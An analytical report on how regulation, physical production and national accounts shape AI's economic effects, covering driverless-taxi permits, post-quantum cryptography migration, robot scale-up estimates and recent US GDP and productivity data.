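About a fifth of US workers hold an occupational licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Suppose the law reserved all of their work for people and AI did everything else. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output could rise up to 25-fold if displaced workers moved into the licensed jobs. But licensing slows entry to those jobs, and if nobody could move, the limit would be fivefold. Most licences reserve only part of a job, though, and governments can change them. In January 2026, for example, Utah waived some of its rules so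 that Doctronic's AI system could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

Liability law lets firms act without prior permission but makes someone pay for mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Under this kind of rule, a firm can start using AI at once if it can afford to compensate people for errors, which is much easier for a small refund than for a missed tumour.

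The EU's AI Act sets conditions in advance for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of a medical device. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and allow a person to oversee the system. These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

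The postponement came partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Companies avoid the extra costs for up to 16 months, and job applicants go without the extra protection for the same period. The delay may not speed up adoption, since a cautious hospital may prefer to wait until it knows what a compliant system looks like.

### Building data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

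The votes don't show that construction will slow nationally. Opponents have often already organised in the towns that hold votes, and a developer can look for another town that wants the tax revenue. Moving still takes time, because a new site needs land, permits and a power connection. Electricity supply can delay a project even where everyone wants it.

Even residents who use AI every day have good reason to object to a data centre, because they get the noise and the demand on local water while most of its users live elsewhere. After so many defeats, it would be sensible for developers to try paying for grid upgrades or sharing revenue with the town. That would cost them money but avoid some of the delay.

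### Why driverless taxis took so long

How much laws, standards and public consent set the pace for self-driving cars depends partly on when one thinks the technology worked. The 2005 race that Charles Jones uses as his starting point took place in a desert, without ordinary traffic. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. In late 2017, Waymo started running cars in a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat, and in October 2020 it opened a driverless service there to the public.

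Waymo spent most of those 11 years getting its cars to drive well enough, and the law accounts for very little of that time. Arizona gave Waymo the same kind of permit as any ride-hailing company, and from 2018 the state asked operators to certify that their cars could obey traffic law and stop safely after a fault.

California asked for much more. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the cars, and its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger services.

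| Permission | What it allowed | When Waymo got it |
|---|---|---|
| DMV driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel, given $5 million of insurance, a remote link to the car and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters | October 2018 |
| DMV deployment | Use beyond testing, at first with a safety driver | September 2021 |
| CPUC driverless pilot | Carrying the public without charging | November 2022 |
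| CPUC driverless deployment | Charging fares | August 2023 |

Waymo began giving its own staff driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022. If the cars were ready for paying customers then, the rules delayed paid service by 17 months, or about a tenth of the time since 2009. The actual delay due to the rules was probably shorter, because Waymo was still improving the cars. Waymo was also slow to use some of its permissions. California approved its driverless service on freeways in March 2024, but Waymo didn't offer the public freeway rides until November 2025.

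Money was another obstacle. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Waymo's rival Cruise before it stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. In February 2026, Waymo announced that it had raised $16 billion and was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. It had roughly 3,000 cars, so each gave about 19 rides a day. Uber handles well over 200 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide. Even with every permit, Waymo could approach that number only by buying many more cars and building depots to charge and clean them.

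Part of the delay is hard to classify as either legal or technical, because it takes time to find out whether a car is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to go without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is

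−ln(0.05) / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Three thousand cars would take five months, but regulators would not want that many unproven cars on the road. They could reasonably grant permission in stages, since each stage supplies evidence for the next. Less serious crashes also provide evidence sooner because they are more common. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers over 25 million miles.

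The rules also let regulators act on a real safety problem. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the car's safety. Waymo kept its permits and continued to operate.

In other places the law is the main obstacle. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 for lack of support in the legislature. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

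Faster AI research would make these legal delays matter more. If it had made everything except California's permits ten times as fast, San Francisco would have had paid driverless taxis in under three years instead of more than 14, and the permits would have taken up about half of that shorter wait.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

While testing models before release, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used online. They announced this in December without naming the algorithms, and they see no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). Post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, already exists as a replacement. Governments wanted it because a large quantum computer could break the current methods.

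Cryptography has two main uses here. Key establishment lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, so that nobody else can read their messages. Digital signatures prove that a website is genuine or that a software update comes from its maker.

The first step in protecting the economy is to agree on standards. The US standards agency NIST had done most of this before AI found the weaknesses. From 2016 to 2024 it ran an open competition in which anyone could submit an algorithm or try to break one. AI could probably shorten such a contest, but people trust the winning algorithms because they have withstood years of attempts to break them.

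That trust can still weaken. A few days before the joint announcement, Anthropic published a separate result that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the result poses no practical threat but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Organisations therefore need systems that let them change algorithms again without rebuilding everything. A third standard, described in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), uses different mathematics and could serve as a fallback, though its signatures are larger and slower.

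Next, companies have to build the standards into products. Goldberg and Voci report in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* that post-quantum encryption already protects over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare, the internet company that published their article. Deployment followed quickly after web engineers agreed on a single method. Vendors of IPsec, which protects connections between private networks, shipped incompatible versions, which delayed the change by years. Routers, email servers, databases and identity systems are also behind, and the switch to post-quantum digital signatures has barely begun anywhere.

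US federal buyers then need proof that a product's cryptography works. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* reports that this certification takes 18 to 30 months and that the queue before a review can begin is close to two years. Only 16 post-quantum implementations had passed by September 2026, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). The White House's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gives officials until 19 December to speed up the process, but R Street saw no sign of this at the start of September. The tests are useful because a flaw such as predictable "random" numbers could make a new product less safe than the one it replaces.

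Installation comes last, and much of it has to happen in order. An organisation has to find out where it uses the old encryption methods, then set up new certificate authorities (which vouch for the identity of websites and devices) before it can issue new certificates. It also has to re-sign its software and update its equipment. Some equipment can't be updated, and the National Security Agency warns that some of what organisations buy today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Finally, someone has to switch off the old methods, because otherwise an attacker can force a connection to use them.

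| Who | What must change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, critical ones first | First half of 2027 |
| Google and Cloudflare | Their own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key establishment in their most sensitive systems | End of 2030 |
| Federal contractors | Compliance with the new standards, under a rule still to come | End of 2030 |
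| US federal agencies | Signatures in their most sensitive systems | End of 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |
| Other operators of critical infrastructure | Help with planning only | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years, but then brought their own date forward. They are young companies with many engineers and probably little old equipment. A water company may have pumping-station controllers that it bought to last for decades, and the order sets it no deadline unless it holds government contracts. *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, says the order doesn't define which contractors it covers.

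The official dates also put encryption before signatures, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer exists, but can't forge a signature until then. The AI discoveries may undermine this reasoning, because if they ever led to a practical attack on signatures that runs on ordinary computers, forgery could become possible before the 2031 deadline.

Chan and colleagues suggest that defences against cyberattacks could keep pace with AI-driven threats because both are largely digital. In this case AI could do much of the digital work, such as searching code for old algorithms and rewriting it, but it would help much less with the certification queue or the pumping stations. The work as a whole adds little to economic output, since a bank with new cryptography offers the same accounts as before. In 2024 the White House estimated the cost for federal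 agencies alone at about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems.

### Would competition loosen the rules?

Competition has loosened rules before. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving Uber cars because Uber had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them. In March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe while its safety driver was not watching the road. The governor suspended Uber's tests, but Waymo continued testing.

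Countries face similar pressure over AI models. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, warns that US limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. OpenAI complied with the limits on GPT-5.6 but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of verifying international agreements, so that a country could slow down without falling behind.

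But rivalry can also make governments stricter when a rule protects them from the rival. The two AI companies argue that old cryptography should be replaced faster because American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* but set no date.

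Fast progress seems more likely to tighten controls than to remove them. The administration that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models three days after launch had promised to keep government out of the industry's way, as Axios' *AI+ Government* notes. Controls imposed that quickly are easy to misuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration's long feud with Anthropic mattered more than the danger of the models.

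Chan and colleagues propose writing rules in advance and activating them as evidence of danger appears. One option is a limit on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Unlike a control on releases, such a limit could slow automated AI research itself and everything that depends on it. They also warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except the one it favours.

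Public consent can disappear faster than any of these rules can change. Cruise spent years collecting its California permits and lost them 22 days after one crash. If faster AI research let companies enter many regulated industries at about the same time, accidents would probably also happen closer together, and regulators might go beyond suspending the company responsible.

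## How soon could software gains become machines and buildings?

Most household spending pays for things that somebody has to grow, build, transport or do in person. In 2023, American households spent about 63% of their budgets on housing, transport and food, and another 8% on health care, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Better software can plan a delivery or design a house, but somebody still has to drive the van and lay the bricks. Rents wouldn't fall much until builders put up many more homes.

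About 41% of US employees worked in mainly physical occupations in May 2023, according to the Bureau's occupational survey. This figure covers farming, construction, repair, factory work, transport, cleaning, food service, personal care and health-care support, but excludes nurses, police officers and others whose work is partly physical.

### The argument for an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that physical production would accelerate once AI could do all cognitive work. At first, AI would direct human workers. For instance, it could guide an apprentice with a camera and an earpiece through fitting a boiler pump, while AI at the pump factory worked out a faster production line. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the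 workers. Once robots could also build factories, power plants and more robots, the supply of workers would no longer limit output. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that industry could then double about once a year with today's physical technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a wider range for the doubling time, from months to a few years.

The tenfold gain is the hardest part to believe. The nearest precedents come from the Second World War. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that US tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year during the war and fighter output 2.8-fold. But the tank makers took over car plants and their workers. An economy can't expand every industry at once by moving workers between them, so AI would have to make each worker about ten times as productive. There is no evidence yet of gains on that scale in physical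 work.

The yearly doubling has better support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, derives a similar figure from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If x lists each industry's yearly output, the fastest possible growth rate g satisfies

g·K·x = x − A·x − D·x,

where A·x is the materials and power that production uses up, D·x is the equipment that wears out, and K·x is all the equipment and buildings that production needs. Whatever remains after running costs and wear becomes new capacity.

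Suppose an economy has a single industry, which makes machines. Producing a dollar of output a year requires 80 cents' worth of equipment, and each year it uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents' worth of the equipment. Reinvesting the remaining 40 cents expands the stock of equipment at a rate of 50% a year, so g is 0.5 and output doubles in about 17 months.

For the real tables, Binder's more detailed *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) gives a doubling time for output of about 15 months if machines run as many hours as they do now (a growth rate of 0.56 a year), and about 11 months if they run nearly around the clock (0.79 a year). Robots hardly slow this growth because Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes,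 output would still double in a little over two years.

These speeds apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry, reinvests everything it makes and has robots for every job. Binder responds to doubts about the robots by arguing that a few human tasks wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to the last one. The earlier formula for workers who move gives the same result, even at an elasticity of substitution of zero. Both calculations assume that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs.

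None of this is a forecast of GDP, because the cost disease would shift spending toward whatever stayed scarce. Binder considers babysitters and doctors irrelevant to the growth rate because factories can expand without them. But families would still need their services, so steel output could double several times while the cost of looking after an elderly parent hardly changed.

### Why chips take longer than software

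AI runs on physical equipment, so some of its feedback loops depend on factories. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and robots make more chips. The last two columns of the table come from their *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). The chances are for each loop on its own and don't account for regulation or other human obstacles.

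| Loop | Main delay | Doublings of output per doubling of input | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 1.2 | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring a new technology into production | About 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build a new plant | Above 1 (no figure given) | 80% |

Chip design is desk work, like software, but AI companies have less access to it. Much of the knowledge passes between engineers inside other firms, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. A plant can start printing a new design within weeks, but at the rate Nvidia's sales have grown, it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Past research on chips brought very high returns, but future returns may be lower because some experts think the current technology is close to its physical limits.

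Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because robots can build more robots and chip plants. With twice as many robots, they can build twice as many of both, and output more than doubles if the robots also get better. But this loop starts only when robots can do all the work of mining, construction and manufacturing. The forecast is that AI will take over this loop last, so 80% is the chance that chip production accelerates after the hardest part is done.

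### What robots can do now

Robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, in which the best system's relative ability rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. General language models, which control a robot by writing code, now hold the top two places. Across 21 such models, those with better coding scores usually controlled robots better, so gains in software skill seem to carry over to physical work. The newest leaders control robots even better than their coding scores predict, and Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically for robots.

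On the hardest tasks with real robots, however, the best language model succeeds only one time in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model charges. That is $230 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot, or nearly eight times the wage used in Binder's six-week payback estimate. Playground calculates that if the pace of progress since September continued for another year, the success rate would reach about nine in ten, and a completed task would take three minutes and cost $12. At the slower pace of the past two years, the success rate would reach only about a quarter. Two models released eight days apart account for much of the recent jump, so the slower forecast is at least as credible.

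Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten household and industrial tasks five times. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 runs, and no run ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

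A simulated robot also has no worn joints or greasy camera lens. In RoboColiseum, another simulation, all four language models tested scored lower when camera images were noisy or partly blocked, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. They also did worse than a specialised robot model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles.

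In November, Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable of this kind. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 used the model to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed and put them into the matching containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a container of ten would be right only about two-thirds of the time, and somebody would have to check every container.

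Humanoids have done much worse at varied work than at repetitive work such as sorting brackets. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an Apollo robot using the previous model, from July, picked things up from the floor in 46% of attempts. It unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. The new model's success rates are 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the task, so even a doubling might raise the 36% only to 72%. None of these tests involved a robot building or repairing another robot, which the last stage of an industrial explosion requires.

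### From today's fleet to 1% of the workforce

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production has been doubling every six months. Most buyers want them for research or marketing, so this growth is little evidence of demand for useful robots. Factories buy about 570,000 industrial arms a year to do real work, and those annual sales take about eight years to double.

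The world now has about 85,000 humanoid robots if production kept up its pace in 2026. The table shows how the fleet would grow if it doubled every year from here. About 3.6 billion people work worldwide, so 1% of the workforce is 36 million.

| End of year | Humanoid robots | Compared with human workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 85,000 | 0.002% |
| 2028 | 340,000 | 0.01% |
| 2030 | 1.4 million | 0.04% |
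| 2032 | 5.4 million | 0.15% |
| 2034 | 22 million | 0.6% |
| 2035 | 44 million | 1.2% |

The robot fleet passes 1% of the human workforce in 2035, or one year later if today's fleet is only half as large as estimated. The robots would equal the whole human workforce less than seven years after passing 1%. Few of them could replace a person for an hour at present, but a robot that worked day and night at a person's pace would put in more than four times a full-time worker's hours. Headcount may therefore understate how much work the robots could do. If they all worked those hours, the fleet would supply 1% of human working time in 2033.

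To double the number of humanoid robots in 2035, factories would have to make about 22 million in one year. The supply of precision gears is the tightest limit on production today. A humanoid needs about six planetary gearboxes, and the world makes three million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if all of them went into humanoids. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many gears. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though a US car plant can switch products in six to ten months.

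Denain and Rivière consider a case where very capable robots cause a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They find it plausible that production would reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, even under ordinary human managers. If production reached the middle of that range and then doubled every year, the number of humanoids would pass 1% of the workforce around the end of 2032, about three years earlier than in the table.

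The figure is much higher if car factories switch to making robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1.5 tonnes each. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that half of this capacity by weight could go into 80-kilogram robots, which works out at about 840 million a year. But robots need precision gears, which are much harder to make per kilogram than car bodies.

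Humanoid robots and their prices vary widely. Unitree sells the child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla hopes to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000, but Binder estimates that humanoids in general currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that robots could follow solar panels, which became about 20% cheaper each time cumulative production doubled. At that rate, the nine doublings in the table would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $13,000. Much depends on the actuators that move the joints, which make up 40% to 60% of the cost of parts. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many of the most expensive parts are not yet ready to produce large volumes.

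### Chip plants and power supply

A chip plant takes far longer to build than a car factory. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took from April 2022 to December 2024.

Binder doubts that this would hold back an industrial explosion, because chips are a small share of the equipment such an economy needs. In the comments on the detailed version, a reader objected that extra money may not speed up an industry this complex by much. Binder admitted that the model might obscure this problem by including the industry in a larger sector. The objection is stronger for the advanced chips that run AI than for the simpler chips that control motors, because a single company, ASML, makes all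 the machines that print the advanced chips' finest features.

Electricity supply grows most slowly in Binder's own model. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) starts from today's US economy and looks for the fastest route to one that mostly makes machines. Machinery production can double within months because the country makes so little of it compared with what rapid growth would need. Power supply takes longer because it is already a large industry and expensive to expand. If the economy saved half its output and new equipment took six months to come into use, energy production would double in 4.3 years, then again in another 2.3.

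The first doubling has a precedent. China roughly doubled its electricity generation between 2002 and 2007 with human workers, although it started from a much lower level per person than the US has now. No large economy has doubled its power supply in 2.3 years. The six-month delay also looks optimistic for the US. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical power project completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier. AI could shorten the studies and queues that take up much of that time, but local opposition, like that to data centres, could lengthen it again.

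### Minerals and savings

As miners use up the best deposits, they need more equipment for each tonne of metal. Binder expects them to need two to three times as much for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings of the economy. Because mining is about 1% of output, that lowers the maximum growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77. The time needed to open new mines could be a bigger problem than the cost of the extra equipment. The International Energy Agency reported in 2021 that mines had taken more than 16 years on average to get from discovery to production. Most of that time passes before construction starts, so quicker exploration and permits would help more than robots that dig faster.

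Oil is scarcer, and building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of what remains. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, an economy running on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would double in closer to two years than one.

People would also have to save enough to pay for this construction. US investment is about 18% of GDP, of which about 13 points go into buildings, equipment and housing. The 4.3-year estimate for doubling energy production assumes a 50% saving rate, which China reached around 2010. Living standards don't have to fall in the model, because factories run day and night and the extra output pays for the investment. With a 30% saving rate and a one-year construction delay, the doubling takes 6.7 years.

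Even a small start might be enough. In a simpler calculation, Binder imagines investors putting a fixed share of GDP into a separate, entirely robot-run industry that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, and still doubles in about twelve if it is 0.1%, because nearly all the growth comes from the robots' own output.

Another reader asked who would buy everything, since people can only use so many cars. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. Investors would readily buy a robot that paid for itself in six weeks, but if the model alone cost $230 an hour, they would do better to hire a person.

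## What has reached output, productivity and jobs so far?

Spending on data centres and equipment to build AI already shows clearly in the US national accounts. AI may also help staff at firms that use it produce more, but most firms report no such gain yet.

It is too early to look for much effect from AI R&D automation itself. Claude took on most of its share of Anthropic's AI R&D work only after March 2026, but the best data on productivity end in 2024 and the largest survey of firms ended in January 2026.

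### Why imported chips add so little

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M.

Statisticians subtract imports because the other items already include foreign goods. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) shows where AI fits into these accounts. The table uses the paper's categories, but the amounts are invented.

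| Purchase | How the accounts record it | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A US cloud company buys a $1 million server from Mexico | Investment, offset by imports | None |
| The company pays US builders and suppliers $1 million for a data centre | Investment | +$1 million |
| An AI company rents $1 million of US compute to train a model | Investment in R&D | +$1 million |
| A German firm rents $1 million of compute in Ohio | Exports | +$1 million |
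| A household pays $240 for a year's use of a chatbot | Consumption | +$240 |
| A US bank rents $1 million of compute to answer customers | An input to banking | None, unless the bank's own output rises |

Training a model adds to GDP whether or not anyone finds the model useful, because statisticians generally value research at its cost when they calculate GDP. If automation let a laboratory make twice as many discoveries for the same money, GDP would not change at first.

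Most of the money for a data centre goes on servers. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and many of the servers are assembled abroad. In the first nine months of 2025, US server imports were worth almost twice as much as a year earlier, and they came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to annualised GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, before subtracting imports. After subtracting them, it added about 0.3 points in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. They put this net contribution at around 20% of growth over the period, though their quarterly figures imply a share closer to 15%. Household spending added more in every quarter.

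These estimates are rough. Some imported computers are laptops for households, so Soto and colleagues scale down the trade figures before subtracting them. The accounts may also miss some of the value of Nvidia's American design work when factories abroad make the chips.

### The boom in late 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Business spending on information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% in the first estimate for the quarter, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as computer and software investment added, according to calculations in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports,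 Revised* (2026).

Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth, and concludes that AI spending is holding the economy back. This is misleading because the same equipment also counted as investment, so the net effect was close to zero. Some companies were also rushing to import equipment before new tariffs on 4 December, so both imports and investment may drop in the following months.

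The economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025, without subtracting imports. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that GDP would have been only about 0.3% lower without the data centres. Without the stock market boom that came with them, GDP would have been about 0.6% lower and unemployment 0.3 percentage points higher.

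The stock market affects output because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites a Banque de France estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents for each dollar their shares gain, and that these gains produced about half of US consumption growth in 2025. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share prices would cut spending by about $80 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of consumer spending. This part of the boom depends on investors' expectations of AI, and it could disappear before anyone knows whether those expectations were right.

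AI construction also competes with other work. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025 and that builders in some areas can't find workers. Prices of computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Higher interest rates and the deportation of construction workers have probably also contributed to the decline in other building.

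Finished data centres add to GDP again when they sell computing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. A fully rented rack would pay for itself in less than nine months, so sales could soon add as much to GDP as construction did. But those rents are advertised prices, and large customers negotiate discounts. Many of the customers are also AI companies training more models, so sales are only weak evidence that AI is helping hospitals or haulage firms.

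### What executives have noticed

Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers at three central banks and an Australian university put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that more than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected output per worker. The average gain in productivity was 0.29% over the three years, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year, whereas US labour productivity has recently grown by about 2% a year from all causes.

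The same executives expected much larger effects over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues, who ran the survey, report average forecasts of 1.4% higher productivity, 0.7% lower employment and 0.8% higher output. About two-thirds of the job losses would come from hiring fewer people. US executives forecast 2.3% higher productivity and 1.2% lower employment. In a separate survey, about 3,000 US employees forecast an average productivity gain of 0.9%, but they expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

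Executives could easily miss a small gain. If a heating firm's output per worker rises by 2% in a year, its owner can't tell whether AI contributed a tenth of a percentage point or nothing. But a gain of 5 or 10% would be much harder to miss, so the survey is good evidence that few firms had seen one by January 2026. It doesn't cover the more capable agents released since then.

Other surveys also find that AI has had little effect on total employment, but some effect on its makeup. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed US executives, found that routine clerical jobs were declining while demand for skilled technical staff rose. Large companies expected to cut jobs because of AI, and small ones expected to add a few. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data, found that only 2% of firms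 had reduced employment because of AI. Firms that had built AI into their business functions were more likely to have reduced employment. After accounting for this, the researchers found no link between individual workers' use of AI and reduced employment.

### Can software explain half of productivity growth?

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), economists at Imperial College London and elsewhere, see a much larger effect in the official statistics. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, they attribute half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and software R&D. That is about 1 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth, up from 0.4 points a year between 2012 and 2017.

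The paper adds two effects. The first comes from producing software. The software industries account for about 6.3% of business output, and their TFP grew by 5.6% a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.35 points a year (the paper's figure is 0.37).

The second effect comes from using software. Income from software capital, which here includes the results of software R&D, was about 6.9% of business output. This capital grew by nearly 10% a year relative to labour, so it added 0.67 percentage points to productivity growth. A similar calculation by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel gave 0.27 points for the late 1990s.

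The Imperial figures are compatible with nine in ten executives seeing no effect, mainly because most software isn't AI. The figures include payroll systems, video games and ordinary databases. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about five years into the seven-year period. Even if AI caused the whole increase in software's contribution since 2012–2017, it would account for 0.6 points a year rather than 1.

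A few very productive industries can also raise the national average without most executives noticing. If TFP grew by 5.6% a year in the software industries and not at all elsewhere, the economy would gain about 0.35 percentage points a year. About a third of the effect of using software also occurs within those industries, leaving roughly 0.45 points for firms elsewhere.

The accounting method creates another difference because it assumes that software earns enough to justify its cost. If a firm bought a scheduling program that proved useless, the calculation would still credit software with a contribution and record the shortfall as lower TFP growth. The firm's executives would report no benefit from the program.

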